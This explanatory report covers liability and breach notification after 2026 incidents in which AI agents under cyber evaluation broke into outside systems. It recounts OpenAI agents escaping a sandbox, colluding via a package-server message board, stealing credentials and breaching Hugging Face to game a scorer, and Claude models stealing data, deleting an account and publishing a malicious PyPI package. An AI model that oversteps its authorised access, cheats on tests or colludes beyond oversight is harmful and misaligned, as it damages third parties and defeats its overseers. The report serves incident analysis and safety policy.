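# When AI agents break into other organisations' systems: liability, notification duties and the risk to model hubs

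## Agents, cyber evaluations and model hubs: the background

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. During 2026, several agents undergoing security tests acted against outsiders' computer systems, and some of them got in. The people running the tests had not intended this. The law on computer break-ins developed around human intruders, who generally know whose systems they are breaking into. When an agent breaks in during a test, someone still has to work out who committed the act, whom the companies involved must tell, and who pays for the damage.

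In the best documented case, in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where much of the world downloads AI models and datasets. Agents being tested by an evaluation partner of Anthropic and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also acted against other people's systems without permission.

### Agents and the tests they sit

A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's output includes commands that a computer carries out. A program called a harness passes each command to a tool, returns the result to the model and waits for the next command. In the research environment that OpenAI described in its 2026 technical report on the July incident, an agent's tools could include a command shell, the programming language Python, a browser and a package installer, which fetches ready-made software. The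 cycle can run for hours, with many copies of the model working side by side, too fast for anyone to approve each step. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the intrusion, which recorded about 17,600 separate actions in under five days.

A cyber evaluation tests how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The one under way in July was ExploitGym, which researchers at UC Berkeley, two other American universities and the Max Planck Institute had published in May. The software developer Simon Willison describes it in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). In each of its 898 tasks, the model must turn a known flaw in popular software, such as the Linux kernel, into a working attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on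 the design and helped to run it on their own models. In the published results, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, while most of the other models solved fewer than 15.

Developers usually run such tests with the safeguards off. A commercial model refuses many hacking requests, and separate programs called classifiers block activity that looks dangerous. With these safeguards on, a low score might mean that the model cannot hack, or only that the safeguards stopped it. A developer needs to know what the model can do without safeguards to decide how strong they should be, so OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate the models' maximal ability. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Joshua Saxe, a security specialist formerly at Meta, who said this was "totally normal" and had been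 for years. The reasoning is sound, but it means that a developer's most capable model runs with the fewest restraints. In July, that model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release.

Many cyber evaluations are modelled on capture the flag, a contest in which security students and professionals have long trained. The organiser hides a secret string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately weak system. A contestant who breaks in can read the flag and submit it, and a program checks the answer. Scoring is quick and needs no judge, but the flag proves a break-in only if there is no other way to get it. A contestant who finds the organiser's answer sheet gets the same score. ExploitGym uses real flaws instead of invented puzzles, but it has the same weakness. OpenAI's agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks and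 went there to look for them.

Agents in these evaluations are meant to be confined by a sandbox, a computing environment that keeps whatever runs inside it away from other systems and the internet. OpenAI gave each run its own container, a walled-off portion of a machine with its own files and programs, and controlled its network traffic from outside the container. Complete isolation is awkward because programming work constantly requires extra packages, so OpenAI let agents fetch them through an internal server that kept copies of public packages. ExploitGym had made a similar compromise, allowing routine package installation and a few necessary tools but blocking every other outside address. The software that provides this limited access can itself have flaws.

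Experts differ on how much it would help to secure test environments better. Saxe thought OpenAI should probably have found a way to "air gap" the test, leaving it no connection to the outside world, though he added that he did not know the details of the set-up. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the incident with a colleague and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls a strategy based only on securing the test environment a "losing battle", since agents will be better at finding holes in six months' time. Their views are fairly close, because Saxe was describing a precaution that was available in July, while Cotra was warning that such precautions may not keep working for long as agents improve.

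### Credentials, platforms and accounts

A credential is a password, key or access token that lets its holder act as a given user or service. An access token is a long string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. The platform checks the token and grants the rights attached to it, which may include reading or changing an account's files. It cannot tell from the token alone whether the account's owner sent it. People accidentally leave tokens in public code and datasets, and OpenAI's agents found and used several of these.

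A platform's servers, like its users, hold credentials, which they use to connect to one another and to rented cloud storage. These credentials usually give access to far more than one person's account. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identifies credentials and machine identities as what turns a foothold into a breach. This happened at Hugging Face, where the agents moved from exposed user tokens to credentials for the production system, the live system that serves real users.

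So the question "was this company hacked?" can have more than one correct answer. A customer of Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power, ran a public application there for CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. An OpenAI agent took control of the customer's container and used it as a launching point. The customer suffered an intrusion, but Modal has confirmed that its platform and the isolation between customers were not breached. At a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", agents used a publicly exposed credential to enter one user's account and kept stolen material there. OpenAI found no evidence of effects on the service beyond that account. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the agents got into the platform itself and through it reached users' private data.

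### What a model hub does

A model hub is a shared platform where people publish and download AI models, datasets and small applications. A model is mostly a set of files holding its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without going back to its maker. Hugging Face, one such hub, keeps this material in repositories, which are folders that record every change, and hosts applications called Spaces that visitors can try in a browser. Companies and universities can pool their work in a shared organisation account and keep datasets private for licensing or privacy reasons, so the hub holds a good deal that the public never sees.

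A model hub differs from an ordinary file store in two ways. Programs can load a dataset directly from the hub with one line of code, often without anyone looking at the files first. The hub also opens the files people upload, for instance to display a dataset's contents on its page, so its servers routinely process files made by strangers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the start of the July intrusion to this processing.

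According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report that Hugging Face published at the end of November, the platform now has more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, and it added about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of the year. In September, software that identified itself as an agent created roughly one in seven new repositories.

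NVIDIA said in September, when it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the hub. Hugging Face (2026) reported in spring that it had 13 million users the previous year. The research paper *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes it as the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. Publishers rely on it as heavily as downloaders do. The American research institute Ai2 (2026), which releases its models together with their training data, stores nearly two petabytes (about two million gigabytes) there. Science also depends on the hub, though less visibly. At the latest rounds of the three main machine-learning conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones.

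The dependence is less widely spread than raw counts suggest. The Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻 (2026) reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, citing Hugging Face's summer figures, that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Tampering could therefore reach a large share of the field if it hit one of the few popular repositories, but would reach almost nobody if the repository were picked at random. Hugging Face found no evidence that the July intruders had altered any public model, dataset or Space.

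### The parties

The same roles recur from one incident to the next, although the companies filling them change.

| Party | Role | In the July 2026 case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Built the model | OpenAI |
| Operator | Was running the agent when it acted | OpenAI |
| Evaluation partner | Tests a developer's model from outside, and so may be the operator | None; OpenAI ran the test itself |
| Vendor of a flawed tool | Made software whose weakness the agent exploited | JFrog, maker of the package server Artifactory |
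| Platform | Provides the service that the agent entered or used | Hugging Face, Modal, "Organization 1" |
| Platform's customer | Has an account or runs an application on the platform | Hugging Face users with exposed tokens; the customer behind the CyberGym application; one account holder at "Organization 1" |
| People whose data the platform holds | May appear in datasets, account records or messages, with or without an account of their own | In its July disclosure Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data |

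OpenAI had more than one role in the incident. It was a customer of Hugging Face, and on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it got in touch to ask whether its own data was safe. Three days later it found evidence that the intruders might be its own agents. It was also a victim in a sense, because agents in the same series of tests had broken into its research systems.

OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory on its own premises, so the agents exploited JFrog's product without entering JFrog's cloud service. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) cites release notes in which JFrog credits OpenAI for eight separate vulnerabilities. JFrog shipped a flawed product and OpenAI relied on it to contain a hacking test, so both contributed to the outcome, and a claimant would want to distinguish between their contributions.

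### Three situations that look alike

In the first kind of case, a criminal directs an agent to break into a company. This is familiar even though the agent is new, because a person wanted the intrusion and used a tool to carry it out. Hugging Face took the July attack for a case of this kind. In its 16 July disclosure, the company referred throughout to an "attacker" and speculated about whether that attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model with none. It also reported the matter to law enforcement. Server logs record an intruder's actions, which can look much the same whether or not a person wanted the intrusion.

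An agent can also overstep while working for an authorised user. In a mild case on a personal laptop, Willison asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to help with a fault in a web page's layout, and it set up its own web servers to investigate. Nothing belonging to anyone else was involved, so if the agent had deleted the wrong files, the dispute would have been between a user and a supplier, who already have a contract.

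The 2026 incidents fit neither description. In each, an agent under test acted against a third party that had no contract with the operator about the test and did not know it was happening. The operator had not asked for the intrusion, but it had asked for a kind of hacking. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that might have stopped its agents.

The dispute over whether such an agent has "gone rogue" is about more than wording. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it had not: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied in effect that breaking into another company was never an acceptable way to do it, and that "rogue" is fair if it means conduct far outside what OpenAI intended. Cotra's findings support Hobbhahn's view. After the agents had the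 answers, they kept working together and turned to the system that would score them and might catch them cheating, which is hard to describe as simply carrying out the task. Still, Woodward's view draws attention to the people who set the task and chose the conditions, and they are the ones a court can question. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

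### Four legal questions

Computer-misuse statutes make unauthorised access a crime. This broadly means entering a computer system without the permission of someone entitled to give it, though the exact test varies by statute. Each statute also has a mental element, the state of mind required for liability, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. If no employee chose the target or knew of the intrusion while it was happening, whose state of mind would a prosecutor have to prove?

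A claim for compensation may succeed even if no crime took place. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. The open questions are whether it could recover those costs and whether it would claim against the operator, the developer (if that is a different organisation) or the vendor of the flawed tool. The customers whose accounts and containers the agents used might also have claims.

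A personal data breach is a security failure by which personal data is lost, altered, disclosed or accessed without authority. Many legal systems require an organisation that suffers one to tell a regulator, the people affected, or both. For several days, Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder but not whose it was, and OpenAI did not know that its own agent was responsible. The incident therefore also raises the question of which of them owed notice, to whom, and from what date.

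Newer laws require AI developers to report certain incidents to the authorities whether or not personal data leaked. Legislators wrote these laws largely with released products in mind, but the model that did most of the damage in July was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. This raises the question of whether a break-in during an internal test counts as a reportable incident.

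## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

Almost everything the public knows about what the agents did inside OpenAI's network comes from OpenAI. It published a technical report on 26 August, and three outside researchers who had studied part of the same record published their own report the same day. Hugging Face described the intrusion into its servers on 16 July and again, in far more detail, on 27 July. The accounts match on the main events but differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face and on when some steps happened.

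### Warnings from April to July

By 20 April, almost twelve weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI's agents were writing files to the internal server that was meant only to supply them with software packages. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory. On 8 May, in a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. According to OpenAI, the agent tried to make the package server fetch the documents, which failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the server worked as a message board. The agents did not need to hack the server to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same credential for it.

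In the earliest case OpenAI describes, on 13 May, an agent used an outsider's Hugging Face credential. The agent, which was allowed web access, was looking for the same missing file. It guessed that the file came from Hugging Face and searched there with a user's token that was already public. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a small application on the platform that relayed web traffic.

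OpenAI has no evidence that these episodes, which occurred in unrelated research, led to the July intrusion. But in them, its agents were already acting on Hugging Face under other people's names more than six weeks before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team also noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.

A month later, on 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test used a flaw in Artifactory to make themselves administrators of the package server and created their own user accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, but OpenAI's report does not explain why.

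The agents kept going for another week, and late on 4 July their traffic knocked the server out. Responders found the next day that the agents had administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had found. A rebuilt server came into service on 6 July, the day OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. An agent reached a public website again at 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC).

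The restart is probably stronger evidence than the June alert that OpenAI should have foreseen the intrusion. On 27 June the responders were looking at odd behaviour on an internal network. By 6 July the company knew that agents in this test had taken over a server that was supposed to limit what they could reach, and it then closed one hole and ran the test again.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know of the message board or see why it mattered. Its responders had identified the board nine days earlier, so this explains the decision but does not really excuse it. Rebuilding the server also could not undo the agents' training. OpenAI had trained the research prototype during the weeks when the message board was available, and on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents running on the prototype found a new way to post notes on the rebuilt server.

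### From the package server to Hugging Face's clusters

On 9 July an agent got past OpenAI's network controls through a separate flaw in Artifactory that JFrog did not yet know about. The agents then needed somewhere outside OpenAI to work from, and they used the CyberGym application that Modal's customer had left open to the public. Hugging Face's technical summary, which Schneier quotes, describes this application as the agents' base for the entire campaign.

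The two companies give different times for when the agents first had full control of the outside machine. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, puts the first recovered command with full control at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed case is at 11:34. Hugging Face may have seen more, because the companies worked partly from different logs and Hugging Face had copied some of the agents' own logs from the application while expelling them.

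On 10 July an agent came across 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning an agent uploaded a specially made dataset. It caused a dataset-processing worker, one of the Hugging Face machines that open uploaded files, to return its own settings, including credentials for the production system. (The later section on model hubs explains how a dataset can do this.) By 16:07 an agent was running its own commands on a worker.

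The agents then went from that one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as a unit) in under 13 hours. Along the way they collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud storage, code repositories, staff messaging service and private network. They used the network credentials to connect the Modal customer's machine to the private network, which let them copy source code that outsiders could not normally reach.

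| What the agents reached | Extent | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Actions recovered from logs, 9 to 13 July | About 17,600, in about 6,280 groups | Hugging Face |
| Dataset-processing workers that ran the agents' commands | 41 | OpenAI |
| Production machines under the agents' full control | At least one | OpenAI |
| Private Hugging Face code repositories copied | Four | OpenAI |
| Customer datasets accessed | Five | Hugging Face |

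Hugging Face judged from the names and files of the five customer datasets that they probably held challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and CyberGym. It said the only customer records the agents read were technical data about search queries sent to the dataset server. This is little data for an intruder with administrator rights to take, and it fits the companies' view that the agents were focused almost entirely on the test.

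A private 731-megabyte CyberGym file that the agents stole ended up in OpenAI's research environment on 12 July, eight days before the company realised that its agents were involved. Other stolen material passed through public repositories on Hugging Face, where the agents left commands and collected results. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* carries an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer, whose monitoring had automatically catalogued two of those repositories. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 files, including stolen ones with their contents largely intact. The files covered less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Since one company's routine monitoring picked up this material, others could have found it too.

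Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had checked its published packages and its container images, the templates from which its software runs, for tampering and found them clean. Its 27 July account also found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages. On 13 July the agents modified a private source repository and proposed a code change, which triggered an automated test run, but nobody merged or released the change. OpenAI says that agents "repurposed" a public dataset repository to hold stolen data, but does not identify the repository's owner. Neither company's account gives a person who downloaded a well-known model that week a reason to distrust it. However, HiddenLayer notes that both accounts were reconstructed from whatever the logging systems kept.

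The research prototype did most of this, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, also took part. One GPT-5.6 agent, running without its usual safeguards, repeated the break-in on a different worker. Another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. GPT-5.6's involvement makes it harder to argue that the incident concerned only an unreleased model.

### Why the agents did it

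Both companies explained the intrusion as an attempt to steal test answers. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym. The outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a somewhat different view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Drawing on more than a thousand unredacted transcripts that OpenAI had shared, they concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

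Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and would fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face because they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs there would show them how to get past this check without using that flaw.

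This second explanation fits the evidence better, since agents that could already generate flags had little use for stolen ones. It also explains why activity fell on 12 July, when many runs had ended and the material from Hugging Face had not helped with the scorer. The datasets the agents opened do seem to have contained solutions, so they were at least partly searching for answers. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and no source has found any intent to harm Hugging Face or its users.

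About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the activity was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the research to be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. It is uncertain how much legal weight this reasoning carries, because computer-crime laws concern a person's state of mind. The reasoning does make it hard to describe the intrusion as a mistake about who owned the systems.

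Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might have no solution, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. Those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to start probing their surroundings and find the board.

Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned full credit. OpenAI later reviewed the prototype's training runs and found that this kind of cheating had become more common as the runs went on.

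Several parts of what OpenAI calls a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" predated July, though the combination may have been unexpected. The message board dated from May, the benchmark's creators had flagged the impossible tasks, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the prototype to be persistent. The rise in cheating is the part OpenAI can most fairly say it learned about afterwards, although it also describes this general kind of cheating as a long-standing problem in AI research.

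### Two investigations of one intrusion

Hugging Face detected the break-in with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. Several signals that might have looked minor on their own pointed to an intrusion when taken together. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It also fixed the weaknesses in its dataset processing and advised all users to replace their access tokens.

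Hugging Face's investigators first tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so they blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left its premises. The analysis took hours, when the company would normally have expected it to take days.

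Safeguards much like those OpenAI had switched off for its agents delayed the people investigating the attack. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, and did not treat the delay as an argument against safeguards. The advice is sensible, but much easier to follow for a company with its own AI hardware than for a small firm. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work.

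OpenAI's discovery began with a different problem on its own research systems, where a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 on 19 July. Agents were still at work there six days after Hugging Face had expelled them. Some ran on another unreleased model, which had found keys and code left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that more than two and a half hours after the alert, agents were able to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

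OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the connection between their investigations almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored at "Organization 1", and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the exchange from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August.

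| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Detects and expels an intruder | Keeps the evaluations running, unaware of the intrusion |
| 16 July | Discloses the intrusion; does not know who is behind it | Has not connected it with its own tests |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI as a worried customer | Asks whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | Still does not know the source | Receives an alert about its own systems and starts stopping the tests |
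| 20 July | Confirms that the credentials match | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Is already working with OpenAI on the investigation | Admits publicly that its models did it |
| 27–28 July | Publishes its technical timeline, including the five customer datasets | Names Artifactory and discloses four outside accounts |
| 26 August | Has published its main findings | Publishes its technical report |

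Nine days passed between the first break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery of what its agents had done. OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and the public the next. The dates in the table matter for the later section on breach notification laws, because the deadlines in those laws often run from when an organisation becomes aware of a breach.

### Other organisations drawn in

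Modal's customer was in the most awkward position. The agents took control of its container on 9 July and used it to relay traffic, publish results and enter Hugging Face's private network. Hugging Face's investigators therefore saw the attack coming from the customer's machine. An organisation in that position may have to show that it was not the attacker before it can complain as a victim. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists a news report in which an executive disclosed that the agent had compromised a customer "at a second tech firm". The customer's application required no login, which made the agents' work easier and could also matter in a dispute over how much of the loss the customer should bear.

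At Organization 1, the agents got into an account with a credential they had found on 9 July in a public archive of pasted text. Until 13 July, they used the account to store stolen credentials, responses from Hugging Face's systems and attack files. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent also added a label to one of the account owner's existing repositories. OpenAI later preserved copies of the agents' public files in the account and arranged for the originals to be removed.

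In an update to its first statement on 28 July, OpenAI also counted four accounts on four services that agents had entered as part of the Hugging Face incident. The agents had used one as a relay and another for storage. They had only read from the other two, which played no part in the break-in. The company also mentioned "a few accounts" that agents had entered during other evaluations, and said it would keep notifying the owners of the services directly. It made no separate promise to the account holders, who are often not the owners of the services. Agents also used ordinary public tools, such as websites that take screenshots or store pasted text, without breaking into them.

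JFrog had to repair flaws in Artifactory, a product that other organisations also run on their own premises, although JFrog itself suffered no intrusion. Anyone who had not installed the repair remained exposed. OpenAI reported the first flaw on 6 July, before the agents entered Hugging Face, but the agents got out through a different flaw. OpenAI later helped JFrog to reproduce the problems and test the patches, and JFrog released a fix in version 7.161.

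### OpenAI's remedies and the gaps in its account

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July and removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents had been running. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. Four days later it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

As longer-term measures, OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls. Automated monitors check the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or attempts to get around security, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

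OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but when an alert went off on 27 June, people investigated it and let the run continue. The new rule about pausing therefore seems the more important change. If it had applied in June, the responders should have stopped the run, because they had established that the alert was real.

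OpenAI seems to have already known the value of such monitoring. In the same week as its admission, it published a post about models that work on their own for long periods. According to a summary of the post by the website Agentpedia, OpenAI had paused limited internal access to a model after failures during internal use, then added new tests and monitoring of the model's actions over a whole task. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that it had deliberately left these safeguards off in the ExploitGym evaluation. The safeguards appear to make a large difference. In early experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT.

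Critics have focused on how much OpenAI disclosed. At the end of July, the *Fortune* reporter Forlini contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with the seven points OpenAI had added to its statement (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). The technical report a month later answered much of that complaint, but Forlini still found things the company had not disclosed (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

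Some of the omissions are directly relevant to liability. OpenAI does not name Organization 1 or explain who approved the restart on 7 July and what they knew about the previous fortnight. It says it is still separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. That review would cover the decisions a court would most want to examine.

The outside investigation could not fill these gaps. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the events during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text except an outline of the terms of the work. The researchers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Their findings on the agents' behaviour therefore deserve a good deal of trust, but they cannot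 be used to check what OpenAI's managers knew or decided.

On 3 August Schneier asked why the United States was not prosecuting OpenAI under its main computer-crime law, a question covered in the section on that law. He added that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

Hugging Face responded more mildly. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the trade publication Help Net Security (2026) that the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The publication judged that the two companies' cooperation had settled the matter between them, but left open who would pay the next time a model escaped from a test. The article appeared on 22 July, before Hugging Face published its findings on customer datasets and before OpenAI disclosed the other accounts. OpenAI's August report mentions no payment to Hugging Face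 and no agreement to give up claims. Modal's customer and the account holders whose credentials the agents used would still have their own losses to consider, whatever the two companies had settled.

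## Anthropic's models in misconfigured tests, January to July 2026

OpenAI's admission on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic found three break-ins by its Claude models within two days of starting, and a fourth in August. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers the first three. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds the fourth and takes back part of the earlier explanation.

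All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an Israeli security company that examines unreleased models for several large developers. Each test was a capture-the-flag challenge with a fictional target. According to the prompts, which Anthropic describes as its own, Claude had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, so Claude, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out of a sandbox. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. A model that believed its prompt had some reason to treat anything it could reach as part of the exercise.

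The four models ran without classifiers, as is usual in such tests, but still had their safety training. Two of them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were production models. Their conduct is therefore some evidence of how Anthropic's production models behave without classifiers.

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, cites human error and time pressure and says staff had not set up the "isolation guards" as intended. Neither company has publicly explained what the misunderstanding was or whose it was.

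### Opus 4.7 and the company with the wrong name

In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched more widely and came across a real company with a nearly identical name. According to Anthropic, Claude downloaded the email addresses of all users of the company's live application, read their data and chat histories, and deleted an account. It stopped when the application no longer responded. Three other runs of the same test attacked the same company.

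In July, Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found, and mentioned stolen credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. It did not mention the deleted account until September. Losing data harms the company and the user concerned in a different way from having it copied.

Other developers' models probably attacked this company too. Claude found user accounts there with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that different models, run for several of the firm's customers, targeted the same domain. The company would find it hard to prove which developer's model caused which damage.

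When Anthropic replayed the run and questioned Opus 4.7, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real. It also answered 75% of the time that it had authorisation, usually on the assumption that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. When asked who exactly had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. The model had therefore recognised the company as real but was wrong about having permission, which it had hardly tried to check. The question of who owned the system came up in only 1.5% of reruns.

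### Mythos 5 and the PyPI package

Anthropic considers Claude Mythos 5's conduct the most worrying of the four cases. While trying to break into another fictional company, Claude found a document with instructions for staff to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's computers to install it.

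Claude spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account. It looked for a phone number to register with, then for money to buy one, and tried to use credentials for online payment processors. It eventually found an email service that PyPI accepted. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that a human contestant taking these steps would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise.

PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but by then it had run on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials, and Claude used them to enter the vendor's live database. Claude was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

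Claude had published the package where anyone could install it, and only by luck did it reach mainly companies that handle malware professionally. Anthropic's July count of three affected organisations includes the vendor whose database Claude entered but apparently not the other 14 organisations, although Claude's code also ran on their machines.

### The research model that stopped

The third case involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic rates about as capable as Mythos 5. The target machine shut down midway through Claude's task because its 24-hour limit ran out. Claude searched for the machine and reached the internet. After a long series of tests, it concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet and assumed that neighbouring machines were targets set up for other contestants.

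Claude scanned about 9,000 addresses. Anthropic first wrote that the model had got into several neighbouring systems, but corrected the number to one the next day. On that system, Claude downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

In July, Anthropic took some comfort in the newest of the three models being the only one to stop by itself. But when Anthropic later reran the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. The model would have had more chances to stop after that, but nobody could have relied on it to do so.

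In another experiment, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model stopped within four turns of finding its target gone. This suggests Claude attacked other organisations' systems largely because the test gave it no acceptable way to end the task unsuccessfully.

### The January run of Opus 4.6

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and entered the command to abort. The command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. Claude tried seven more times during the run.

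In between, Claude found another organisation's machine and, in a file there, a password that gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter and read one person's personal information. The run ended when Claude reached its token limit. Anthropic is less concerned about this model's character than about the others' because it tried to quit. The case reflects worse on the company, because a fault on Anthropic's side kept the agent running after it had asked to stop.

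### Two searches and the wait for notice

Anthropic began its first search on 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day. The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. To save time, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant records, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had access. Staff came across that set, which included the January break-in, in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

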